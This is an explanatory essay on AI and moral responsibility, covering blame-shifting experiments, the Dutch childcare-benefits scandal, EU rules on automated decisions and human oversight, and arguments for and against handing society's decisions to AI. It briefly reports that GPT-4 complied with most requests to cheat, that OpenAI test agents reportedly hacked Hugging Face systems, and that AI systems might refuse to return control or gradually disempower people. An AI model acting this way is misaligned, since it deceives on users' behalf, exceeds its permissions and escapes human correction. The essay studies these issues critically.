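Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, and juror B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's. In 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. In 27 per cent of those cases, the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

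The 73 per cent figure is alarming only if the company should take on all of the AI's fault, but the researchers wrote two of the four cases so that the company had no causal role. The 27 per cent is better evidence of misplaced blame. However, no group of jurors repeated the task with the AI still included, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds.

### Whether an AI adviser can share the blame

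Some philosophers have asked whether an AI moral adviser could bear some responsibility for what its users do. One argument against this draws on Aristotle, who excused people who act under force or in ignorance. On this view, a responsible agent must start its own actions, act without coercion, know the circumstances, and deliberate about the moral meaning of its actions. The argument is that a chatbot does not meet these conditions because users set its purpose, developers determine its training, and it has only the information users give it and no moral experience.

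Parts of this argument would also exempt a human ethics consultant, who waits to be asked and depends on the physician's description of the case. Yet she may well share the blame for reckless advice. A better reason to exempt the chatbot is that blaming someone means asking them to recognise a wrong and make up for it. The consultant can feel guilty, apologise and lose her reputation. A developer can retrain the chatbot, but this is closer to repairing it than to holding it responsible. If a future system could care about having given bad advice, this reason would no longer apply.

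Even if the chatbot were partly to blame, the physician would not necessarily be less to blame. Shares of blame, unlike shares of compensation, don't have to add up to 100 per cent, so two people who together push a car off a cliff can each be fully to blame.

People nevertheless tend to divide blame. In experiments reported in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held a human user less responsible for an outcome when an AI assistant was active than when it was switched off, although they mostly regarded the assistant as a tool. They also praised the assistant for preventing an accident more than they blamed it for causing one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to the scenario lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Participants still held developers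 causally responsible, which suggests that developers don't avoid responsibility as easily as the gap argument implies.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* cites evidence that people tend to blame the machine when doing so serves their own interests. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr worries that the more human AI systems seem, the more easily the companies that build them can dodge responsibility.

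### Delegating to avoid responsibility

If people can shift some of the blame to a machine, they have a reason to delegate unpleasant choices to it. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested this by asking participants to choose between a $5 donation that would buy a malaria net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out the choice for one participant in ten. Half the participants could delegate the choice to an AI and the other half to another participant, and anyone who delegated would never learn the outcome.

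| Study | Delegated to the AI (%) | Delegated to a person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 800 people | 17 | 6.75 |
| Larger study, about 4,800 people | 27.8 | 18.3 |
| Larger study, real donations only | 29.7 | 15.9 |
| Larger study, hypothetical donations only | 25.9 | 20.7 |

When the donation was real, people delegated more often to the AI and less often to a person. Hüholt and Szech think that people wanted to escape the burden of a real choice, and that the AI gave them a respectable way to do so. Handing a moral choice to a random stranger looks like evasion, but handing it to an AI can look like consulting something more competent. People who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63). Those who could delegate only to a person gave the AI the same rating either way.

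The reasons people gave fit this account less well. In the first study, 44 per cent of those who delegated to a person said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19 per cent of those who delegated to the AI. But far more people delegated to the AI, so about a dozen people in each group gave this reason. Most of the difference in group size came from people who said their delegate would make a better decision, about 30 in the AI group and one in the other. They may have sincerely believed this, but the researchers had told them nothing about the AI, which was a neural network trained to imitate other participants.

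Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to share with a stranger. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the transfer, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 per cent did, and they gave significantly less than the others. Generous people, who presumably feel worse about keeping the money, were more likely than selfish people to involve ChatGPT. This suggests that involving it made keeping the money easier, and that the difference did not arise only because people who already planned to give less chose to involve it.

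*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined how people's honesty depends on the way they instruct a machine. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report them.

| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants (%) |
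|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95 |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75 |
| Chose the data to train the machine | About 50 |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15 |

Cheating was most common when people didn't have to tell the machine explicitly to cheat. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine lie and avoid thinking of the lie as their own. The dial may also explain some of the effect, since intermediate settings encourage people to compromise.

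In a second study, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did, regardless of how they had to instruct the machine. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the instructions were vague. The result suggests that people took advantage of vagueness when they had it but did not seek it out. The die-roll task also gave no clear evidence that people who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

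*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent of requests to cheat fully, while human agents complied with 42 per cent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may refuse more often. The experiment still shows that delegating to AI can remove a safeguard, the possibility that an employee might refuse a dishonest order. A hospital manager who wants fewer long-stay patients would have to ask physicians to turn them away, and some would object. The manager could instead set the triage software to "maximise throughput" and never mention those patients.

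### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model that learned from past claims to score applications for the likelihood of error or fraud. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and according to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, not having it raised the score.

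The officials who examined these applications received no information about why the model had given a high score. They could ask parents for more documents, but they could not tell whether a family was under suspicion because of its paperwork or its nationality, and they could not give the parents a reason.

The model selected families for scrutiny, but other decisions ruined them. The authority read the law as requiring parents who could not account for even a small part of their childcare costs to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. It classed many of them as acting with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. A separate anti-fraud team, without needing a risk score, stopped the benefits of hundreds of families who used the same childminding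 agency.

Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Like juror C, the parents were victims who had been blamed, and they had been treated as guilty for years.

In December 2020, the parliamentary committee report *Unprecedented Injustice* criticised the government, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after the election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, so one part of the state paid another. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and tens of thousands have qualified.

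People chose the nationality indicator, wrote the repayment rule and defended it in court, so this was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Some were also warned. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted wrongly towards the families at the childminding agency and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. The scandal is a better example of many hands, combined with what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a public accountability gap, in which citizens cannot get an explanation for a public body's decision. The cabinet's resignation was a form of political accountability, but parents did not learn from it why the authority had picked them.

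### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

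The word "solely" lets an organisation have an employee approve each output and then argue that the article doesn't apply because a human made the decision. In the Dutch case, officials looked at the files the model selected but could not see why it had selected them.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but refused to disclose how it weighted the data, calling the weighting a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

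The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision, and the lender, which had, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In a 2025 case, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

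The ruling could apply to the allocation of the intensive-care bed. If physicians refuse nearly everyone the software scores below 30 per cent, the score may count as the decision, even though a physician signs each refusal. The hospital would then need to rely on one of the exceptions, such as consent, which the patient may be too ill to give. The court did not specify how much reliance on a score is too much, so a hospital would need records of how often its physicians depart from the score and why. The EU's AI Act separately requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

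A right to contest a refusal is of little use to a patient who needs the bed within the hour. If she survived, she could ask afterwards for an explanation, which should reveal the old blood test if it included the data behind the 28 per cent. But the regulation does not cover the data of people who have died, and leaves each member state to decide on any rules for such data. If she died, her family would depend on national law or on the hospital's willingness to explain.

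## Human oversight of ethical recommendations

Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, override or stop a machine's recommendation. A patient who is refused an intensive-care bed because of a software error may not live to contest it, so she depends on someone noticing the error before the refusal takes effect. The overseer needs relevant information, enough time, the competence to judge the case, and the authority to overrule the machine without penalty.

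Suppose the software recommends refusing the patient because of an out-of-date blood test, and hospital policy lets the physician overrule it with one click. Her veto can still fail if any of these conditions is not met.

| Missing condition | How the veto fails |
|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows "28 per cent: refuse" without the date of the test, so she sees nothing to object to |
| Time | The date is three screens away, and she has ninety seconds |
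| Competence | She sees the date, but it is her first night in the unit and she doesn't know that a new result could add eight points |
| Authority | She clicks "override", but the bed manager follows the software until a consultant countersigns, and nobody can reach one |
| No penalty | Each override requires a written justification and lowers her monthly rating, while agreeing requires nothing |

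In every row, the hospital could truthfully tell an inspector that its policy gives a physician the last word.

Oversight can do harm even when all five conditions hold. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. If physicians overrule 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations but also 9 of the 90 right ones, errors rise from 10 to 13. At this error rate, oversight reduces errors only if physicians overrule wrong recommendations more than nine times as readily as right ones. This calculation works for mistakes such as the blood test. When the disagreement is about how much equal treatment should count, an override replaces the software's weights with the physician's. She can do that knowingly only if the software shows her its weights.

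### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

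Being aware of a bias does not prevent it, as the Pakistani diagnostic trial showed with physicians trained to check a model's output.

The hospital also has a duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time or protection from penalties, though a court might decide that "support" includes them.

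The European Commission describes two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk under the AI Act. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs a third-party assessment, as many medical devices do. The other covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the draft guidelines state only that emergency triage systems "may qualify". The Commission's draft examples also include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for a healthcare service, which is close to what threshold software does in a public hospital. A general chatbot that a physician consults on her own initiative probably falls outside both categories, because they depend on the system's intended purpose.

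Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, does not apply yet. An amending regulation signed in July 2026 kept the article's wording but postponed it from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. For products, the Commission may limit the requirement where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

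Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore install triage software in early 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies, which typically permit a risky algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight expect this person to understand the algorithm, feel free to overrule it, and not defer to it too readily. Green argues that people cannot reliably do this, so the condition leaves most of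 the risk in place. The condition is meant to restrain flawed algorithms, but it can legitimise them by making them look safe, and it lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

Some of the evidence comes from Green's experiments with Yiling Chen. In a 2019 experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's predictions still did worse than the algorithm alone and could not judge how accurate it was.

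A 2021 experiment with 2,140 people is more relevant to ethics, because participants had to make decisions as well as predictions. Risk scores improved their predictions, but also made them more sensitive to risk when deciding whether to detain a defendant and more cautious about granting government loans. The scores had changed how much weight participants gave risk relative to other considerations. A veto does little to prevent this, because the software has made no error for the overseer to catch. A figure of 28 per cent in large type could similarly lead the physician to give prognosis more weight than she otherwise would.

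Green's argument is still relevant to policy. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are "on a tight schedule" (quoted in Ford School, *In the Media*, 2025).

### Testing the overseers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since run a large test of whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people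 who had done well.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally often. Those working alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Yet participants often overruled the systems. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues see as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. People can evidently overrule a machine often and still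 be influenced by its bias, so a hospital should not treat a high rate of overrides as proof that oversight works.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This fairly describes what happened, but most participants had a financial incentive not to overrule the AI, since they would have earned more by always following it, even the discriminatory one. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The experiment does not show what overseers would do if their employer rewarded them for catching discrimination.

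Other evidence suggests that people sometimes fail even without such a conflict. Walter (2023) describes an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

Human oversight can work, even though badly designed oversight can fail. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples, such as people who intervened when their autonomous car was getting into danger. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues is better evidence. A fault had caused software at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to display some wrong risk scores. The hotline workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could also use the call and the family's records to judge the risk.

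Green doubts that better design will be enough. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval. Walter would likewise use human overseers only where they have proved effective. Both sides, however, want evidence from the particular setting. For example, a hospital could plant old blood tests in simulated cases and count how many its physicians catch. Regulators would find it harder to set a pass mark because effective oversight is difficult to define, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out.

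### Designs that keep the judgement with the person

Several designs aim to make overseers think for themselves. Most of the evidence for them comes from factual tasks, where researchers can count mistakes.

The physician could record her own verdict before seeing the machine's, so that she can compare the two. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar measures with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The measures reduced over-reliance on a faulty AI, but people liked them less than simpler designs. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who gave their own answer first took no longer, but agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first may therefore make people less willing to accept an AI's advice without helping them tell when it is wrong. Wolff's last study suggests that deciding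 first does not reliably help with moral questions either.

Another design lists considerations without giving a verdict, so the physician has to weigh them. Lozano (2026) makes a similar philosophical case in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, arguing that clinical software should support human judgement through dialogue. The experimental evidence comes only from factual tasks. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) found that people made better choices about nutrition whether they received an AI's explanation alone or with its recommendation, but they learned only when they received the explanation alone. Reaching a conclusion unaided takes the physician more time and effort. She may also overlook whatever the list omits, so she should write down her own considerations before reading it.

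The system could instead present the strongest case against her provisional verdict, which would counteract a chatbot's tendency to agree with her. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models argued for opposite answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not see. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. On moral questions, Tamura and colleagues' trolley experiment suggests that an opposing case can change people's minds, but not that they judge better afterwards. The main drawback, besides the reading time, is that a hesitant physician may abandon a sound decision after reading a good argument against it.

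When several AI systems give conflicting advice, the person consulting them has no single answer to follow. Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin reported in 2024 that always showing a second opinion reduced over-reliance on an AI, but also made people reject more of its good advice. Their tasks were factual, and Wolff's study of conflicting moral advice paired an AI with a human, not with another AI. Comparing answers takes time, and agreement between systems may be misleading because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

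Finally, the system could abstain when the options are close, leaving the decision to a human who then knows that the case is difficult. The evidence again comes only from factual tasks. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues found in 2022 that people identified animals in photographs more accurately when they knew that the AI had passed a case to them but could not see its guess. However, abstaining gives staff no help with the hardest cases, and they may trust the system too much when it does answer. The hospital also has to define "close" itself, since the language models in the kidney study hardly ever treated a case as a tie.

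### The last bed, step by step

A hospital could combine most of these measures by testing its physicians on simulated cases with planted errors, authorising them to overrule the software, and promising not to count overrides against them. Suppose a physician there has one free bed, about fifteen minutes to decide, and a patient two points below the threshold, this time with an up-to-date blood test.

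1. The software shows the patient's chance of recovery as 28 per cent with intensive care and 10 per cent without. It gives a margin of error of 22 to 34 per cent for the first figure, and the date of every test. The physician checks the dates.
2. She records a provisional verdict and her main reason. She would admit the patient, because the bed is free and the patient needs it now.
3. She writes down what else matters, and the software adds anything she has missed. It points out that the unit refused two patients at 29 per cent last month.
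4. The software compares the options. Admission would raise this patient's chance by 18 points. Holding the bed would raise a typical later patient's chance by 40 points, if one arrives and cannot get a bed elsewhere. Past records put the probability of that between 35 and 60 per cent, so holding the bed is worth between 14 and 24 points. Because 18 lies within this range, the software abstains.
5. It then gives the best case against her provisional verdict, which is that the two patients last month had slightly better prospects and got no exception.
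6. Close cases go to a second physician, who reads the facts and gives an opinion before hearing hers. If no colleague is free, she consults a model from a different developer.
7. The two physicians agree on a 24-hour trial of intensive care. The hospital's published rule allows this for any patient whose margin of error includes the threshold, provided that a bed is free. She signs the decision and explains it to the family in her own words.

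If she had only two minutes, she would check the dates, decide, and go through the other steps with a colleague afterwards. Each month, someone who took no part in the decisions reviews a sample of them. The sample should include cases in which the physician agreed with the software, because unnoticed errors would be among those. The hospital also repeats the test with planted errors every year, and if its physicians still miss most of them, it should change the procedure or stop using the software.

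## Whether to hand over society's largest decisions

A hospital can stop using triage software if its physicians keep missing the software's mistakes. Some people would give AI systems authority over larger decisions, such as how to govern a country, where it might be impossible to stop using them. A handoff, or handover, is the deliberate transfer of society's high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems.

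### Performing a task, advising and governing

Suppose a health ministry has an AI system design a cancer drug. The system is performing a task whose goal people have set. If the ministry asks the system how to divide the budget between cancer care and mental health, and the minister then decides, the system is advising. If the law lets the system set the budget and nobody can reverse its choice, the system is governing.

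The boundaries between advising, carrying out a task and governing are not sharp. A minister who signs every recommendation from a system unread has in practice handed it the decisions. A task can also include a policy choice. The UK liver transplant score, for example, capped predicted survival at five years, which put young adults at a disadvantage. It helps to ask who chooses the goals and trade-offs, and whether people can still change them.

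### The case for handoff

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a utilitarian blogger with the pen name Bentham's Bulldog argues in detail for letting AI govern. The blogger wrote the essay while visiting the research organisation Forethought.

1. AI systems could become more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for good character and evolution did not.
2. They could become far better at difficult decisions, such as how to stop small groups from using new technology to destroy a civilisation.
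3. They could decide faster, which will matter if technology changes very quickly.
4. People who keep control will probably make grave moral errors, even with AI advice.
5. Therefore, most high-stakes decisions should pass to AI systems.
6. These systems should revise their values through reflection, because otherwise they might make today's moral errors permanent.

The fifth step also needs an unstated premise, that whoever would decide best should have the power to decide.

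Bentham's Bulldog is arguing about whether to hand off, not when, and sets six preconditions.

| Precondition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the system has no hidden aims, either from how it behaves when it could misbehave or from studying its internal workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth and an ability that professional philosophers rate above that of the best humans |
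| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to people before most decisions pass to AI |
| Testing | A record of good lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the largest decisions in consultation with AI |
| No lock-in | Willingness to keep revising its values instead of fixing them permanently |

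These conditions rule out a handoff today because, as Bentham's Bulldog accepts, current models lack consistent and stable preferences. It may also be hard to check whether a system meets the conditions together. The system must keep its values stable but still change them for good reasons, and a person who cannot follow those reasons cannot tell whether a change comes from moral insight or a malfunction.

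### Would AI systems decide better?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI models are already nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people, and would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. But friendliness in conversation is weak evidence of how a system will behave when it has power. A month after the essay appeared, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of the AI development platform Hugging Face, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Bentham's Bulldog could fairly reply that those agents would have failed the alignment condition, but the incident still shows that friendly chatbots don't mean the condition is close to being met.

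Bentham's Bulldog expects people to find out eventually whether they have solved alignment, because in 500 years they will either know that they have or be dead. But a system with slightly wrong values might keep people alive and comfortable while neglecting something important, and they might never find out.

The premise about ability is the most plausible of the six steps. In November 2026, an Anthropic employee announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Giella (2026) notes in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that many considered this the hardest unsolved problem in mathematics. However, nobody can check a moral verdict the way mathematicians can check a proof. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the worry that more intelligence may help only with verifiable questions, but thinks there is a decent chance that AI will eventually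 solve the difficult ethical ones too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives some support to the argument from speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) describes political institutions as slow and warns that AI can change beyond recognition in the years that Congress takes to pass a law. But he adds that laws often move slowly for good reasons, because governments have grave powers. The need for speed is a good argument for letting software block a cyberattack within seconds, under rules that people made earlier, but a much weaker one for letting it settle large moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most valuable decisions concern distant parts of space, which would take a very long time to reach, so people should have time to argue about them unless an early choice settles the later ones. The people who build AI also partly control how fast it develops.

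History strongly supports the premise about moral error. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Evan Williams, who doubts that many past societies avoided oppressive discrimination, needless wars and routine torture. It would be surprising if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals, and may later neglect conscious AI systems. Advice might not be enough to correct such errors, since people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it.

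### How much a moral error could cost

Bentham's Bulldog uses two views about the value of a population to illustrate how much harm an error could do. Under totalism, only total welfare matters. Under critical-level theories, an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose an AI system creates 100 billion beings with a welfare of 1 each, and the critical level is 2. The value of this population is +100 billion under totalism but −100 billion under a simple critical-level theory. A government that chose the wrong theory could spend enormous resources making things worse.

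For this reason, Bentham's Bulldog guesses that nearly all possible value lies in worlds close to the best one. A world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories, perhaps through a moral parliament, would have less than a tenth of the best world's value. If people keep control, Bentham's Bulldog expects that nobody will steer the world by any moral theory, and such a world would have less than a tenth of the compromise world's value.

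The case for a handoff depends heavily on these guesses, and it can change completely with the number someone assigns to an outcome that nobody can describe in any detail. Suppose the best world is worth 100, the unsteered one is worth 1, and a handoff either produces the best world or fails. If failure is worth 0, a handoff has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. But if failure is worth −100, because the system fills space with suffering, the chance of success has to be above about 50 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog does not make this calculation, and wants strong evidence of alignment before a handoff.

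The population example also counts against handoff, since an AI system could choose the wrong theory too. Bentham's Bulldog expects the most valuable corrections to be the ones that people most resist. Suppose the system concludes that people should eliminate predators to spare their prey. Some people would call this a moral discovery and others a horrifying mistake, and no experiment could show who was right. Bentham's Bulldog would first establish that the system is good at philosophy and then trust it, but a moral expert is hard to recognise when people can't tell a correct verdict they hate from a mistaken one.

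Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The beginner would certainly make Carlsen play worse. But Carlsen has a long public record of wins, and nobody doubts that he is trying to win. If there were a real chance that he had bet on his opponent, a veto would be a sensible precaution.

### Being right and having authority

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that expertise does not entitle anyone to rule. By that argument, an AI system would not be entitled to rule even if it made better decisions than people do. Similarly, a surgeon may know better than her patient whether he needs an operation, but she is not allowed to operate on a competent adult who refuses. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people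 disagree about who the moral experts are. Results still matter in his account, and part of his defence of democracy is that it tends to make better decisions than chance, but he thinks a procedure can be legitimate without being the most accurate one available.

In 2016, John Danaher extended this concern to rule by algorithm, or "algocracy". He argued that public decisions can lose legitimacy when they rely on algorithms, even if the results improve, because it becomes harder for people to take part in the decisions and understand them. For example, a citizen who loses a benefit because of an algorithm may not be given any reasoning they can challenge, and there may be no official responsible whom they can vote out.

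One reply from Bentham's Bulldog is that most democracies already limit participation. Citizens elect representatives rather than decide every question themselves, children cannot vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should help choose which treatments to develop. Participation may therefore matter only because it leads to good decisions. These examples support handoff less than they seem to, because an irreversible handoff would give people no way out, while voters can remove their representatives, children grow up and get the vote, and a cancer patient can refuse the treatment.

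Another reply is that keeping power in human hands may disenfranchise far more beings. Bentham's Bulldog cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, but warns against taking the number too literally. If those minds are conscious, excluding them from politics could be a terrible injustice, and giving them ordinary political rights would eventually transfer power to them by liberal means.

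The reply deserves serious consideration if digital minds are possible, but it holds only if they have votes as well as protection. Laws can protect children and animals without letting them vote. Software is also easy to copy, so if each copy had a vote, a company running ten billion copies of its model could outvote all humans combined.

The most attractive reply is a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for other galaxies, so they would lose little that they now care about. But they would have to rely on the AI systems to keep the agreement after gaining almost all the resources. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that people might be horrified by what the systems did with their share.

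Consent would answer part of Estlund's objection. If voters chose a limited handover after a long public debate and could reverse it, the system's authority would come from them, not just from its superior judgement. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, finds it hard to see how most of humanity would consent in the visions of handover she hears in San Francisco. Even a unanimous vote would not settle whether one generation may give away the next one's right to govern itself.

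### Concentrated power and lock-in

A handoff would also give people a strong reason to seize control of the system before it took power. Bentham's Bulldog suggests having an international project build the system, or requiring leading models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before it takes effect, with investigators watching for collusion. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to impose its interests, but would protect less against shared mistakes, since the companies train their models on similar text. Someone would also still have to decide which models got a say.

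Lock-in means fixing a set of values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control carries this risk too, because people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. A dictator with obedient AI systems could do the same. Values will change greatly in the long run unless someone locks them in, and locking in today's values would be like ancient Egypt imposing its own on every later society. Since the distant future will look alien either way, Bentham's Bulldog would rather have careful reflection guide the changes than leave them to whichever values spread most easily.

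This is a good argument against trying to preserve present values forever, but people don't have to choose between that and handing society's largest decisions to AI systems. Each generation can change some of its values and leave the next free to change them again.

Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early handoff reversible, through a legal process that lets people take back control, and would train AI systems to be wary of lock-in. However, people in power can hand control to AI whenever they like, but once AI systems are much more capable than people, people can take it back only if the systems let them. The legal process would therefore work only if the alignment condition had been met, and people would need the process most if that condition had not been met.

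A handoff might also happen without anyone choosing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less. Companies and governments that keep people in their jobs may lose out to those that replace them with AI, and the winners can use their wealth to influence law and culture. Bentham's Bulldog thinks even a gradual process would include definite choices, such as whether to give AI control of the legal system. If the paper is right, people may have little real influence left by the time they face that choice.

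### The Pope on life, freedom and force

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV spoke to scientists at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes him in English as saying that "certain decisions must never be delegated", one of his five points. He said that people must always exercise "effective, informed and responsible" oversight of decisions about life, freedom and force. He also warned that putting someone on a target list risks reducing them to a data point. In the full address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he also urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

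The two statements differ slightly. If nobody may delegate a decision, a person has to make it, whereas a requirement for oversight would let a machine make it while a person watches and can intervene. The difference matters for a self-driving car, which has to brake before anyone could approve the decision. The Pope's rule is easiest to apply to deliberate choices about a particular person, such as whether to attack, detain or refuse to treat them, where someone could usually make the decision.

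His reason has more to do with responsibility than accuracy. He said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". Greater accuracy would not resolve this objection, which also rules out the political rights through which Bentham's Bulldog hopes a handoff might happen.

### The dispute of November 2026

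Handoff became the subject of a public dispute between AI companies the following month. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had criticised it in a Harvard lecture in October, and published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which he presented as his own view. The Harvard Crimson reported him as saying that many people in the industry expect AI to take over running institutions because it seems inevitable, not because they think it would be good. He rejected that prediction, pointing out that today's AI has caused less unemployment than people who believed it would once have expected. But he accepted that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

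On 22 November, after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency and control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

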